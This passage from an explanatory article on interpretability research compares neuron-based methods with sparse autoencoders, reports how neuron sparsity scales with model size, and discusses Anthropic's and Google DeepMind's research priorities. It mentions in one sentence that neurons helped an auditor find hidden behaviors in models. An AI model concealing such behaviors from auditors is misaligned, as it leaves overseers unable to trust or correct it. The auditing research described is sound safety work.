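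They also tried neurons on practical tasks, as Google DeepMind's team had done with SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. SAEs had also done worse than such a classifier in Google DeepMind's test. But neurons need neither labels nor training, so they could still be useful when researchers have no examples of the behavior they want to find.

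There is also evidence that the problem gets harder as models grow. In a short pseudonymous post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to predict each token almost as well as before. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Explaining one word from the largest model would therefore mean accounting for far more neurons, even if each one were easy to describe.

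These findings make Google DeepMind's decision about SAEs look better. SAEs exist mainly to separate concepts that neurons supposedly mix together, so if neurons are mostly readable already, the field spent years building a complicated tool for a problem it had misunderstood. But one reason for thinking full explanations were unachievable would also be wrong, and the teams may have reduced their work on the larger goal too soon.

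The mistake supports both sides of the argument about practical tests. If Cammarata is right, much of the field wrongly accepted an appealing idea for years based on a few examples, and stricter testing might have exposed the error earlier. But he found it by spending many months on an old image model, and few researchers could justify that much time after a two-week trial.

Anthropic's team evidently knew about this work when it announced its priorities. Its fellows had published the results ten days earlier, after reading neurons' outputs with a technique the team had developed. But the team had spent the previous year moving away from full explanations, so the neuron findings came too late to affect most of that decision. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know whether the results apply to the leading companies'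 models, whose designs are secret. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could find out fairly cheaply, since they can study neurons without first training an SAE.
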